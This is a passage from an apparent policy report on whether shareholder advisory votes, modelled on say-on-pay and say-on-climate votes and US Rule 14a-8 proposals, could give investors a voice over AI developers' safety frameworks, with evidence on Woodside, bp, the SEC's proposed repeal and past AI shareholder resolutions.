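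Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch found that 55% of 269 companies whose plans ISS had opposed reported changing executive pay in response to the vote. The share rose with the size of the opposition, but it jumped from 32% to 72% when votes against reached 30%. After the 2011 season, ISS had announced that it would penalise companies that crossed this line and did not respond adequately, by recommending votes against their next pay plan and against the directors on their pay committees. A minority of shareholders could therefore trigger a sanction even when the board had won the vote.

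Opposition dropped sharply in 2012 at companies whose changes satisfied ISS, but remained above 40% where ISS still objected. Share prices did not react detectably to the announcement of the changes, even changes that satisfied ISS. Investors apparently did not expect them to make the companies more valuable, so the advisers' influence over boards is not evidence that their advice was good. The two advisers also disagreed about which plans to oppose. Both opposed only 17.9% of the plans that at least one of them opposed.

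Large shareholders were less likely to follow the advisers, presumably because they had more reason to do their own research. The advisers' influence may also decline, since both firms now face growing political pressure (Jones, Vanbastelaer and Grantz, *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress*, 2026).

The threat to directors works even though shareholders seldom carry it out. Support for directors fell at most of the 30 Russell 3000 companies that lost a pay vote in 2025, Business Wire reports. But at S&P 500 companies, the chairs of pay committees averaged 94.5% support, slightly below the 96.3% for all directors. Australia has a stronger version of the threat. Since 2011, if more than 25% of votes go against a company's pay report two years in a row, shareholders must vote on whether the directors have to stand for re-election. This happened at 51 companies between 2011 and 2014. Shareholders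 demanded new elections at twelve of them, and only one of the elections that followed changed the board significantly.

Boards are less responsive to other advisory votes. In *Board of Directors' Responsiveness to Shareholders*, Ertimur, Ferri and Stubben studied 620 shareholder proposals that won a majority between 1997 and 2004. The share that boards carried out almost doubled after 2002, but only to a little over 40%. The number of shareholders in favour, the proposer and the content of the proposal all affected the board's decision. According to the paper's 2010 version, outside directors who carried out such proposals were a fifth less likely to lose their seats than those who did not.

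Boards may respond to pay votes more often partly because they have to explain what they did. The Dodd-Frank Act requires companies to disclose how they responded to the vote. According to VoxEU, Britain's corporate governance code required managements that went against a pay resolution to explain their decision to shareholders. An AI developer could accept the same duty to explain its response without making the vote binding.

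### Conditions that a safety framework lacks

Every listed company reports its chief executive's pay as a sum of money, which ISS can compare with the company's share price and with pay at similar companies. Safety frameworks have no such common measure. But the British votes had their greatest effect on contract terms, which investors could compare without a formula. Investors could compare frameworks the same way, by checking whether each developer must give notice of changes, obtain an outside review or pause under stated conditions.

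Proxy advisers would need a settled method for judging safety frameworks. On pay, the proxy adviser ISS publishes guidelines, and boards know roughly what will satisfy it. No comparable standard exists for safety frameworks, so a developer that lost 30% of the vote would find it harder to work out which change would win those shareholders back.

Holding the vote every year also matters because shareholders can reward a change or punish inaction at the next meeting. Some US companies hold the vote only every three years. Oesch (2016) reports in *Management influence on investors* that companies that adopted this schedule on management's advice were significantly less likely to change pay after a bad result. Safety frameworks change at irregular intervals, but a developer could hold one vote a year on the current text and all changes since the last vote.

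The threat to directors would be harder to reproduce. At Anthropic, shareholders could not replace a majority of the board over a bad framework, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the directors. Evidence from Italy suggests dissent can still have some effect where shareholders have little power to remove the board. Most Italian companies have a controlling shareholder, but boards at the largest companies changed pay after adverse votes, and support among the other shareholders rose from 56% in 2012 to 73% in 2014. At small companies, opposition among these shareholders stayed above 60%.

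Concessions on pay also differ from concessions on safety in who bears the cost. When a British board shortened an executive's notice period, the executive lost money and the shareholders saved it. A stricter commitment to pause could cost shareholders a great deal, so they have less reason to ask for one. None of the changes that boards made in these studies required a company to delay a product.

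## What advisory votes on climate plans have changed

Advisory shareholder votes on companies' climate plans, known as say on climate, are a closer precedent for votes on safety frameworks than say on pay is. Shareholders judge a long, technical document describing what management intends to do, and some critics want the company to give up profitable business. However, there is less evidence on these votes than on say on pay, because far fewer companies hold them and they do so at management's discretion.

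A campaign also called Say on Climate popularised the votes in 2021. It asks companies to disclose their emissions every year, write a plan for managing them and let shareholders vote on the plan. According to *Climate transition plan votes*, a briefing from the international investor network PRI, a board can volunteer its plan for approval, or shareholders can file a resolution that asks for a plan and a vote on it. Filing a resolution is sometimes enough to get a vote. In 2021, shareholders of the Australian oil and gas producer Woodside withdrew such a resolution after the company announced that it would publish a climate report and hold a vote on it the next year.

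The board proposes both the climate plan and the resolution that shareholders vote on. Woodside asked shareholders to approve "an advisory resolution for adoption of the Climate Report 2021", according to PRI's *Woodside Energy Group Ltd*, so a single yes or no covered the company's plans, its progress and its data. Companies also decide whether to hold another vote. Of the ten companies that held their first vote in 2023, none promised to hold one every year and only two promised one every three years, according to MSCI's *Is Say-on-Climate Losing Steam?* (2024).

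### Fewer votes, with support near 90%

The number of votes rose quickly and then fell. In seven European countries it rose from 12 in 2021 to 36 in 2022, according to figures from the advisory firm Georgeson reported in *UK leads as say on climate voting grows across Europe* (Hinks, 2022). Later figures come from the data company MSCI, most recently in its *Say-on-Climate Update* (2025), and from the two main proxy advisers, Glass Lewis in *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends Part 4* (2026) and ISS in *Climate on the Proxy Ballot* (2026). A dash marks a figure missing from the firm's summary.

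| Year | MSCI: votes | MSCI: support | Glass Lewis: votes | Glass Lewis: support | ISS: votes | ISS: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 48 | 87% | 41 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 27 | 91% | – | 89% | low 30s | 89.8% |
| 2024 | 28 | 88% | – | 89% | low 30s | 88.3% |
| 2025 | – | – | 19 | 95% | low 30s | 87.7% |
| 2026 | – | – | 15 | 88.8% | – | – |

Some of the disagreement comes from method, because MSCI includes only companies it rates and counts abstentions as a lack of support. The gap for 2025 is harder to explain. Either the dozen or so extra votes ISS counted met much more opposition, or the two firms calculate support differently. Whether support rose or fell in a particular year therefore depends on the source. But MSCI and Glass Lewis both put the peak in 2022, and average support has stayed close to 90%.

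The practice never took hold in the United States. No company there has held such a vote since 2021, according to Minerva's *2025 Proxy Season Review* (2025). It has also stopped spreading elsewhere. All 15 companies that held a vote in 2026 had held one before. In Britain, the boards of only three of the 350 largest listed companies proposed climate resolutions at meetings up to the end of June 2026, according to Clifford Chance's *2026 AGM season* (2026).

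Because the votes are voluntary, the averages cover only companies that chose to hold a vote, and a board that expects to lose can choose not to. The 90% average is therefore a poor guide to how shareholders would vote on a controversial safety framework.

### Woodside's two votes

Woodside is the best test of what happens when shareholders object, because its plans met record opposition twice. The dispute was mainly about Scope 3 emissions, which for an oil and gas company come largely from customers burning its products, and the use of carbon credits to meet targets for Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Carbon credits pay for emission cuts elsewhere, while Scope 1 and 2 emissions come from the company's own operations and the energy it buys.

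In May 2022, 51.03% of the votes supported Woodside's climate report. The Australasian Centre for Corporate Responsibility (ACCR), a campaign group, said this was the lowest support for any company's plan since such votes began. According to PRI, shareholders complained that Woodside had no tangible Scope 3 target. Sridharan and Jackson reported for Reuters in 2023 that Glass Lewis had opposed the report because Woodside relied on carbon credits instead of changing its operations.

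At the same meeting, 98.66% of the votes supported Woodside's merger with the mining company BHP's petroleum business. Nearly all the shareholders who voted against the climate report must therefore have wanted Woodside to become a much larger oil and gas company. They objected to how it planned to manage its emissions, and few of them can have wanted it to stop producing oil and gas.

The chairman, Richard Goyder, responded that the board "stands behind our climate strategy", according to Petroleum Australia's *Woodside shareholders approve climate report with narrow margin*. The next year's plan closely resembled the one that had barely passed, according to Sridharan and Jackson, and Woodside put off another vote until 2024. In the meantime, it linked executives' pay to emissions measured before subtracting carbon credits, which it says investors had asked for. It also added a second Scope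 3 target, to approve by 2030 clean-energy projects that could together avoid 5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. This target did not require Woodside to reduce the emissions from the gas it sold.

Shareholders voted the new plan down in April 2024, with 58.36% against. MSCI and ISS describe this as the first defeat of a company's climate plan. Grogan reports in *‘A tonne of work’* that the chief executive, Meg O'Neill, said she was disappointed after a "tonne of work" on consultation, and that the company had incorporated a lot of shareholders' feedback since 2022.

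Woodside's *Climate-related Investor Engagement* (2025) gives the company's account of what followed. The board and management held more than 250 meetings with investors on climate in 2024 and heard conflicting demands. Some investors wanted Woodside to wind down production, while others wanted it to keep producing wherever it was competitive. Some wanted an absolute cut in Scope 3 emissions, some a cut per unit of energy, and others thought Scope 3 was the customers' responsibility. A company has an interest in stressing such conflicts because they make inaction look reasonable. Still, the board could not have learned from a count of votes against which of these demands to meet.

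Woodside responded mostly with more information. It published evidence for its forecast of gas demand and a chart of the technologies it could use to cut emissions at its own plants. In 2024 it joined a United Nations partnership on methane, as some investors had requested. It also bought an ammonia plant in Texas that year for $2.35 billion, which took it about halfway to an existing target of investing $5 billion in clean energy by 2030. It refused to set a target for reducing Scope 3 emissions from its gas sales. Woodside did not expect those sales to decline in the coming decades, so it concluded that the target would not be in shareholders' interests.

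Most of the clean-energy commitments did not last. In August 2026, under a new chief executive, Liz Westcott, Woodside abandoned its Scope 3 target and the $5 billion of planned spending, according to Offshore Engineer's *Woodside Energy Reports 7% First-Half Profit Increase*. Westcott said the company had set the targets "in a different market context" and that customers for its clean-energy projects had not appeared. In October, Woodside said it would scale back its investment in the ammonia plant, Offshore Engineer reported. Woodside held no climate vote in 2026 before the August announcement. Glass Lewis lists only two companies outside Europe that held one that year, both Canadian railways.

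Woodside published its next climate plan on 5 November 2026. Woodside's *Climate*, a summary of the plan, keeps the older goal of cutting Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 30% by 2030, after carbon credits, and adds a target of cutting emissions per unit of production by 30% between 2025 and 2035. The company also plans to raise output by 32% by 2032, according to Offshore Engineer. If output rose by that much while emissions per unit fell by 30%, total emissions would fall by less than 8%.

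The company's figures also suggest that some shareholders were right to worry about carbon credits. Woodside met its 2025 target of cutting emissions to 15% below their 2016 to 2020 average, but only by counting credits. Before credits, its 2025 emissions were about 5.5% above that average. It did use 5% fewer credits than in 2024.

The two votes therefore seem to have led Woodside to give explanations and make some secondary commitments, but it kept the parts of the plan that investors most disliked. It may have made even these concessions for other reasons, since it was also facing new disclosure rules and had been under private pressure for years. An AI developer that lost a vote could likewise justify the same thresholds at greater length. It could also add a safeguard and drop it two years later, after competitors had dropped theirs.

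### Asking permission to drop a commitment

bp, the British oil company, had to ask its shareholders before it could go back on an earlier promise. In 2026 its board proposed a resolution to release the company from commitments to publish certain climate information. The resolution failed, with 52.53% of the votes against, according to Clifford Chance. The commitments came from two resolutions that shareholders had approved in earlier years. Barnes and El Moufti (2026), in *Twin-tracks persist in 2026 vote season*, explain why the investors whom their firm, EOS, represents had reason to oppose the release. They feared that bp would become less open about its strategy, its spending and its financial resilience in the long term.

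This vote differed from an ordinary say on climate vote in two ways. bp's board was asking shareholders to release it from commitments, which suggests that it did not feel free to ignore the result, and those commitments concerned disclosure, which costs less than producing less oil. Even so, bp put the change to its shareholders, whereas Woodside's management decided to drop its Scope 3 target and then told shareholders on an earnings call.

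Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy was more like Woodside's announcement than bp's request to its shareholders. To reassure outsiders, a developer could promise to hold an advisory vote before removing specified commitments, even if it kept the right to overrule the result. The bp vote suggests that shareholders may defend an existing promise, at least one that gives them information they want.

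### What a yes means

A shareholder who votes for a climate plan may not think it is a good plan. In *Say-on-Climate Votes*, a study for the investment research company Morningstar, Stewart examined 87 resolutions on climate plans over the three years to June 2023 and found average support of 89%. Average support among 25 asset managers with large European holdings was only 73%, and it fell from 92% in 2021 to around 70% in 2022 and 2023.

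The managers' stated reasons varied more than their votes, as these examples from the study illustrate.

| Manager | Usual vote | What the manager was judging or signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Vanguard | For, in more than 95% of cases | Whether the company's climate disclosure is coherent and comprehensive |
| State Street | For, in more than 95% of cases | Mainly the quality of disclosure |
| BlackRock | For, in more than 95% of cases | Disclosure, and how the company oversees and manages climate risk |
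| Amundi | Withheld support from most plans in 2022 and 2023 | Companies should be more ambitious |
| Abrdn | Abstained on most plans after a policy change in 2023 | A separate vote could weaken the board's own responsibility |
| Dimensional | Against nearly all plans since 2022 | Companies should not hold these votes |

Vanguard could vote for a plan it considered clearly written but too weak, because it was not judging the strategy itself. Amundi and Dimensional could both withhold support from the same plan, although Amundi wanted shareholders to have a say on climate strategy and Dimensional did not. Because shareholders vote for such different reasons, the percentage in favor has no single meaning.

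Woodside also reports that in "some limited instances" investors opposed its plan to protest against the vote being held at all. These protests probably did not decide the 2024 result, since the plan lost by almost 17 percentage points. In 2022 the plan passed by only about 2 points, so a small number of protesters could have turned a modest approval into a near defeat.

A vote on a safety framework could be misread in the same way. An asset manager might approve the framework because the company had described its tests and thresholds clearly, and the company might then announce that investors considered its safeguards adequate. Better ballot wording could reduce this ambiguity.

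### Whether approval protects weak plans

Critics of say on climate mainly argue that shareholders approve plans without examining them, and that approval then makes a weak plan harder to improve. PRI made this argument after the first season of votes. Plans are technical, so judging one takes expertise and time that many investors do not have. Investors who trust management by default will vote yes. The board can then point to the majority whenever somebody asks for more, and individual directors can use it to deflect criticism. A company might also use its own plan to campaign against narrower demands, such as a target for a particular year or a review of its lobbying.

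Supporters of the votes reply that approval gives a board a mandate to spend money on its plan. They also argue that the vote brings better disclosure, press attention and regular discussion with investors. PRI answered that investors could already get most of this through meetings, specific resolutions and votes on directors. It concluded that the risks seemed to outweigh the benefits.

The consistently high support and the near-automatic approval by the three largest index fund managers both fit the charge. But support would also be high if only companies with fairly good plans held votes. And by 2022, the 25 managers Stewart studied were withholding support from some plans. They did so most often in the energy and materials sectors, where climate risk is high, which suggests that they were distinguishing between companies.

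Glass Lewis also counted nearly two thirds fewer votes in 2026 than in 2022, whereas one might expect more boards to seek approval if it were valuable protection. Boards may have decided that a vote was more likely to embarrass them than protect them. They may equally have felt less need for protection because the pressure on them was fading. Average support for shareholders' own climate proposals fell from 18.3% in 2023 to 12.1% in 2025, according to ISS.

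Approval rates cannot show whether winning an advisory vote changes what a company does. That would require comparing companies that won a vote with similar companies that did not hold one. Woodside's record is only suggestive. After narrowly winning its 2022 vote, the company published much the same plan again, as PRI would have predicted, but it also kept the core of its strategy after losing in 2024. Its view of the gas market seems to have mattered more than whether it won the vote.

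Advisory votes may carry a greater risk of false reassurance for safety frameworks than for climate plans, because voters would have less to check a framework against. Investors can check a climate plan against published emissions and several outside standards, and even so PRI found no agreed checklist for a sufficient plan. A developer whose framework won 90% approval could cite the vote to regulators or customers who did not know how little the voters had been able to examine.

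### Voting against directors instead

Many critics of say on climate want investors to use their votes on directors, which can remove someone from the board. Before Woodside's 2024 meeting, Will van de Pol, chief executive of the campaign group Market Forces, said that another large vote against the plan would be "meaningless" unless investors also used those binding votes. His remarks appear in e-mc2.gr's *Major investors leading push against Woodside’s climate plans ahead of AGM*, a copy of a Guardian report. Abrdn's objection also supports voting on directors, because if the board is responsible for strategy, shareholders who dislike the strategy should hold the board to account for it. Minerva finds that investors in the United States, where boards do not offer climate votes, increasingly campaign against directors they blame for environmental, social or governance failures.

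Investors at Woodside have voted against both the climate plan and directors, but far fewer opposed a director. In 2023, nearly 35% voted against one director, Macfarlane, while two directors who were not on the sustainability committee faced little opposition. In 2024, on the day the climate plan lost, Goyder won re-election as chairman with 83.4% of the vote, according to Bloomberg's *Investors Revolt on Climate as Woodside Expands in Oil and Gas* (2024). If roughly the same shareholders took part in both votes, at least 70% of the votes against the plan came from investors who did not vote against the chairman.

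A year later, 19.45% of votes opposed Ann Pickard, who had chaired the sustainability committee since 2017 and overseen both unpopular plans (ACCR, *Dissent against director Woodside 2025 AGM*, 2025). None of these three votes came close to removing a director.

Investors have good reasons to be reluctant to vote against directors over a climate plan. Directors also oversee finance, plant safety and the choice of chief executive, and a shareholder may not want to lose that experience over one policy. A vote against a director is also harder to interpret than a vote against a plan, because the reason could be pay, the share price or the director's record elsewhere. The advisory vote let the majority of Woodside's voters reject the plan without having to vote against the directors who had approved it.

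For the same reason, directors could lose the advisory vote and keep their seats. The advisory vote works better alongside a vote on directors, because shareholders can use the first to show what they object to and the second to threaten the seats of directors who ignore them. This requires shareholders to be both able and willing to remove directors.

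## How a shareholder resolution reaches the ballot, and how AI resolutions have fared

Shareholders of a listed US company can use Rule 14a-8 to ask for a vote on a safety framework, even if the board does not offer one. This federal rule, which dates from 1942, requires companies to include eligible shareholder proposals in the proxy statement, the document they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. In September 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, proposed to repeal the rule.

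A shareholder of an AI developer might file a resolution like this: "Shareholders request that the board hold an annual advisory vote on the company's published safety framework and any material changes to it since the last annual meeting."

### From filing to result

To file a resolution, an investor must have held voting shares worth at least $25,000 for one year, $15,000 for two years or $2,000 for three. Investors cannot combine their holdings to reach these amounts. Someone who buys shares when a developer first lists on the stock market would have to wait at least a year to file.

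The resolution and the argument for it can total at most 500 words. They must reach the company at least 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet (2025), Google's parent company, filed its statement on 25 April 2025 for a meeting on 6 June, so proposals for the next year's meeting were due in late December.

A company may leave a proposal off the ballot on any of 13 grounds (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *In A Historic Change, SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8*, 2026), but it has to show that one of them applies. A developer would probably argue that the resolution concerns its "ordinary business", since managers decide every day how to test and release models. A proposal can survive this objection if it raises an important policy issue and does not micromanage the company. In January 2024, when the SEC's staff still ruled on such disputes, they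 rejected Apple's argument that a proposal on its use of AI concerned ordinary business. A request for a vote is easier to defend than a request for a particular capability threshold, because it leaves the content of the framework to the board.

A developer might also argue that it had already "substantially implemented" the request by publishing its framework, as California law requires. That argument would be weak, because publication doesn't give shareholders a vote. It would be stronger if the board had already promised a vote every three years.

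If the company prints the proposal, the board can print a statement opposing it. In August 2026, for example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble opposed a proposal to preserve shareholders' filing rights. Among other objections, it called the proposal premature because the SEC had not yet proposed any change, according to Reuters' *Microsoft to keep shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (2026). The SEC proposed a change less than three weeks later.

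Supporters of a resolution can answer the board in public. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026), a statement filed with the SEC, argues for a proposal at Microsoft's meeting on 8 December 2026. The proposal asks Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers who use its AI and cloud services to abuse human rights. A Catholic order and 55 other shareholders filed the proposal, and together they hold more than $300 million of Microsoft's shares.

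At Microsoft's December 2025 meeting, a proposal on the company's use of data in AI received 684 million votes in favour and 4,436 million against. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2025) reports this as 13.36% support, a figure that leaves out 64 million abstentions and 1,138 million shares whose owners had not told their brokers how to vote. Votes in favour made up about 9% of all shares entitled to vote. Companies must publish the result within four business days of the meeting. Microsoft met on a Friday and signed the form the next Monday.

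Even if a majority supported the resolution, the board could decline to hold a vote on the framework, because the resolution is itself advisory. If an investor filed in December 2026, the resolution passed in June 2027 and the board agreed to it, shareholders might first vote on the framework in June 2028. By then, a developer that revised its framework as often as Anthropic does could have changed it several times.

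### A vote that the board offers

A board that wants shareholders' opinion can avoid most of this delay by putting its own advisory resolution on the ballot, as Woodside did with its climate plan. The board needs no minimum shareholding or request from investors, and repealing Rule 14a-8 would not affect its power to do this.

The board would also write the question. It could ask shareholders to approve the whole framework when they might have preferred to vote separately on one weakened commitment. It would recommend a vote in favour, and shareholders who sign the company's proxy card without marking a choice normally have their shares voted as the board recommends. The framework could therefore win more support than it would if shareholders had written the question.

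A shareholder resolution is most useful at a company whose board does not want a vote. Investors can also use one to bargain. In 2021, investors in Woodside withdrew their resolution in return for a vote.

### The SEC stops judging exclusions

Until late 2025, a company that wanted to exclude a proposal usually asked the SEC's staff for a no-action letter, an informal assurance that the staff would not object to the exclusion. The staff handled well over 100 such requests a year. The letters were not binding, but companies, investors and proxy advisers accepted the outcome, according to Mondaq's *The 2026 Shareholder Proposal Exclusion Experience And Takeaways For The 2027 Season* (2026). An investor with $2,000 of shares could therefore get a decision without hiring a lawyer.

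On 17 November 2025, the SEC announced that its staff would no longer give their views on exclusions, except on whether state law made a proposal improper. A company could still get a letter of "no objection", but only by declaring that it had a reasonable basis for the exclusion, and the staff did not check the declaration. A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026) compares the procedure to a rubber stamp. On 14 August 2026, the SEC stopped responding altogether.

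Despite this freedom, companies put most proposals to a vote. Of the 627 proposals that A&O Shearman counts for 2026, 398 went to a vote, or 63.5%, compared with 60% in 2025. By early July 2026, about 135 companies had excluded about 165 proposals, according to Mondaq. Many other companies had reasonable grounds to exclude proposals but included them anyway, because they expected the proposals to get few votes and did not want a lawsuit or a campaign against their directors.

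The bigger change was in what investors filed. They submitted 19% fewer proposals than in 2025. Proposals on social issues, the category that includes most AI resolutions, fell from 209 to 141, while corporate governance proposals rose by about 21%. A&O Shearman suggests that investors may have moved to governance because companies could exclude social and environmental proposals more easily. Investors could present a request for a yearly vote on a safety framework as a governance proposal, though a company that wanted to exclude it would stress that it concerns AI safety.

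Investors who disagree with an exclusion can now only go to court or put pressure on the company. Six sued in 2026, though such cases had been rare for the previous 50 years. Three cases settled quickly. In two, the company agreed to print the proposal, and in the third it agreed to disclose its political contributions for five years. The other three all concerned the ordinary business exclusion, which a resolution on a safety framework would probably face. A&O Shearman describes two of them as essentially resolved in favour of the companies and one in favour of the investor, though one of the two that favoured the companies is still pending. Most of the investors who sued were pension funds, foundations or campaign groups, and an individual with a small holding could seldom afford to sue.

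### Whether Delaware law allows advisory proposals

In a speech in October 2025, SEC chairman Paul Atkins questioned whether advisory proposals are a proper subject for shareholder action at all under the law of Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated. One of the 13 grounds lets a company exclude proposals that are improper under the law of the state where it is incorporated, and Atkins invited companies to use it.

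Delaware's corporation statute gives the board the power to manage the company and gives shareholders specific powers, such as electing directors and approving mergers. It neither mentions a right to make requests nor forbids them. If shareholders can raise only what the statute lets them decide, a company need not print a request for a vote on its safety framework. But companies have printed shareholder requests for decades, and under Rule 14a-8, a proposal worded as a request is presumed proper unless the company shows otherwise.

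The SEC has not resolved the question. In its repeal proposal, it acknowledges that Delaware's statute does not directly address the question, and that other states could differ even if Delaware's position were clear (National Law Review, 2026). Microsoft, for instance, is incorporated in Washington State, not Delaware.

Investors have worded their proposals as requests largely because a binding instruction could interfere with the board's power to manage the company. If Atkins is right that a request is also improper, they cannot raise the subject in either form.

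Shareholders might still be able to amend the company's bylaws, its internal rules, because Delaware law gives them that power. In *CA v. AFSCME* (2008), the Delaware Supreme Court accepted that bylaws may regulate how a board makes decisions but may not dictate the decisions themselves. A bylaw requiring a yearly advisory vote on the safety framework would arguably regulate process, because the board could still ignore the result. A court might disagree, and no AI developer's shareholders are known to have tried it.

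### The proposed repeal

On 16 September 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 14a-8 and leave shareholder proposals to state law and each company's own rules. Its main legal argument, in *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026), is that the rule exceeds the authority Congress gave the agency. The SEC also argues that the rule has forced it to interpret state law and has kept states and companies from developing their own rules.

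A&O Shearman calls the legal argument startling, because if the rule exceeds the SEC's authority now, it presumably has for most of its history. Some of the practical arguments are stronger. Companies must pay to handle proposals, and an investor can use one as leverage for a private aim that other shareholders don't share. The SEC also points out that few proposals win a majority. This is a weaker argument against them, because boards often respond to a large minority, as the votes on executive pay showed.

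The SEC also proposed to change Rule 14a-4, which governs how a company may use shareholders' proxies. Most shareholders vote by proxy, authorising the company's representatives to cast their votes. Without Rule 14a-8, an investor could still raise a proposal at the meeting and send out a separate proxy card, but the company would not have to put the proposal on its own card.

A company currently cannot vote shareholders' proxies at its own discretion on such a proposal if the investor gives notice in time, sends proxy materials to holders of enough shares to pass it, and proves that it did. Companies have therefore felt obliged to print these proposals so that shareholders could give voting instructions. Under the SEC's change, a company could vote the proxies as it liked, no matter how many shareholders the investor had contacted. Its proxy statement would have to describe the proposal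 briefly and say how the company intended to vote, and its proxy card would need a box for shareholders who did not want the company to vote their shares on the proposal.

This could greatly distort an advisory vote. Suppose shareholders with 1,000 shares vote by proxy, and the owners of 300 of these want a yearly vote on the safety framework. If the proposal is on the company's card, it gets 30%. If it isn't, suppose the owners of 60 shares use the investor's card to vote in favour, the owners of another 40 tick the box on the company's card, and the other supporters overlook the box. The company can then vote the remaining 900 shares against the proposal, including 200 whose owners support it. The official result is 60 votes to 900, or about 6% in favour, and the board would learn very little about what its shareholders thought.

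The design of the box would matter a great deal. The SEC's *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) lists alternatives that include a reversed default and a separate box for each proposal. If the default were reversed, the company could vote an owner's shares only if the owner had agreed.

The SEC had not adopted either change by late November 2026, so Rule 14a-8 remained in force. The public could comment until 20 November. Corso's *SEC Told Axing Proposal Rule Could Spur Shareholder Suits* (2026) reports that some commenters warned repeal could lead to more shareholder lawsuits. In *SEC Proposes To Rescind Rule 14a-8 And Streamline Proxy Solicitation Procedural Requirements* (2026), Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner considers adoption likely because Republicans appointed all the current commissioners, but expects strong opposition from activists and institutional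 shareholders, and possibly lawsuits. In *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), A&O Shearman says final versions of some major SEC rules could come in early 2027, but doubts that the reforms will outlast the present administration. In its other article, the firm expects no effect on the 2027 annual meetings. A shareholder who wants to propose a vote on a safety framework therefore probably has one more season under the old rule, without SEC staff to settle disputes.

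### What would remain after repeal

Companies' bylaws usually let shareholders bring business to the annual meeting if they give advance notice. Without Rule 14a-8, investors would have to rely on these bylaws and pay for their own campaigns, which would suit hedge funds and large pension funds better than religious orders or individuals. Some investors would probably vote against directors instead.

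States could write their own rules. Investor advocates fear a "race to the bottom" between Delaware, Texas and other states, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*. Since 2025, Texas has let certain listed companies limit proposals to shareholders who own at least 3% of the voting shares or at least $1 million worth, which is 40 times the highest federal minimum.

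A company can also keep the old rules voluntarily. In September 2026, Microsoft agreed with Paul Chesser of the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative activist group, to keep the existing ownership thresholds through 2027. Chesser told Reuters he hoped other companies would follow. His group had filed similar proposals at Procter & Gamble and Oracle.

Microsoft's promise lasts only a year and, as Reuters describes it, covers who may file a proposal but does not limit the grounds for excluding one. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Rare Move Skips SEC Input to Bar Investor Plan* (2025) reports that in October 2025 Microsoft had excluded a proposal for an independent chairman while a government shutdown kept the SEC from answering its request for support. Microsoft said the proposal had arrived late. An AI developer could make a more useful promise by committing in its bylaws to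 print any eligible request for a vote on its safety framework.

### The results of AI resolutions

Shareholders have voted on dozens of proposals about AI, and none of those listed below passed. Most asked for a report. The most common recent proposal asks a company to assess the risks that improper use of outside data in AI poses to its business "and to public welfare." PRI's *Report on AI data usage oversight at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* and *Report on AI data usage oversight at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* give the 2025 figures for the two companies. *Meta AGM Results*, in the corporate governance newsletter Mr. CorpGov, gives Meta's 2026 figures.

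| Company and meeting | Request | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, December 2023 | Report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation | About 21% |
| Apple, February 2024 | Report on its use of AI and its ethical guidelines | 37.5% |
| Amazon, May 2024 | Board committee on the risks of AI | Failed |
| Alphabet, 2025 | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 12.37% |
| Meta, 2025 | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 9.93% |
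| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 13.36% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on human rights checks, including misuse of AI by customers | 26.34% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on AI tools for oil and gas production | 8.75% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on the risks of censorship in generative AI | 0.69% |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on the use of outside data in AI | 10.2% |
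| Alphabet, June 2026 | Separate proposals on board oversight of AI, AI-generated misinformation and the use of outside data | All failed |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because founders at Alphabet and Meta hold shares with ten votes each, while Microsoft's shares carry one.

No known resolution has asked for a vote on a frontier safety framework or focused on catastrophic risk from AI. Mishra's *A Look at AI-Related Shareholder Proposals at U.S. Companies, 2022-2025*, written for the proxy adviser ISS, lists subjects including privacy, child safety, misinformation, jobs, water use and weapons development. Proposals on board oversight come closest, since a board committee on AI could review a safety framework, but they would not give shareholders a vote on its content.

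A 2026 proposal at Meta is closer in form to a yearly vote on a safety framework. It asked for a yearly vote on executive pay and got 27.1% of the votes, while the AI data proposal at the same meeting got 10.2%. Meta's controlling shareholder, Mark Zuckerberg, voted on both, so his shares alone do not explain the difference. Other investors may be more willing to ask for a regular vote than for another report. That would be encouraging for someone who wanted a yearly vote on a safety framework, but yearly pay votes are already common among US companies, and a vote on a safety framework would be new.

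Cooley reports a similar pattern across US companies in 2026, with governance proposals averaging 34% support and social proposals 15%. Proposals from groups that oppose environmental and social policies averaged 5%. Support for a resolution on a safety framework could therefore depend about as much on how investors classify it as on its wording.

Low support also makes a proposal harder to resubmit. A company may exclude a proposal on a subject that shareholders have voted on in the past five years if the latest vote was within the past three years and support fell below a minimum. The minimum is 5% after one vote, 15% after two and 25% after three or more. The AI data proposal at Meta has had two votes and last received 10.2%, so Meta could exclude it in 2027. To avoid exclusion, a campaign for a vote on a safety framework would need to reach 15% by its second vote and 25% by its third.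 At a company with a controlling shareholder, it could miss these levels even if most other investors voted for it.

### How large investors voted, and what companies conceded

The biggest asset managers have given AI resolutions little support. BlackRock and Vanguard, the two largest, supported very few environmental or social proposals of any kind in 2024 and 2025. They usually objected that a proposal was too prescriptive, asked for something the company already did, or had too little to do with financial returns. A request for a vote on a safety framework could avoid the first two objections more easily than the third. Its supporters would have to explain how a weak framework could cost shareholders money, for example through lawsuits or a ban on a product.

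Some large investors have been more willing to support AI resolutions. Norway's sovereign wealth fund and the British manager Legal & General both supported the 2024 resolution at Apple, which received 37.5% of the vote, far more than the others in the table. It requested basic information that Apple had not published, whereas most AI developers already publish a safety framework. Support for AI resolutions has fallen since then, though less sharply than support for other social proposals, according to Mishra.

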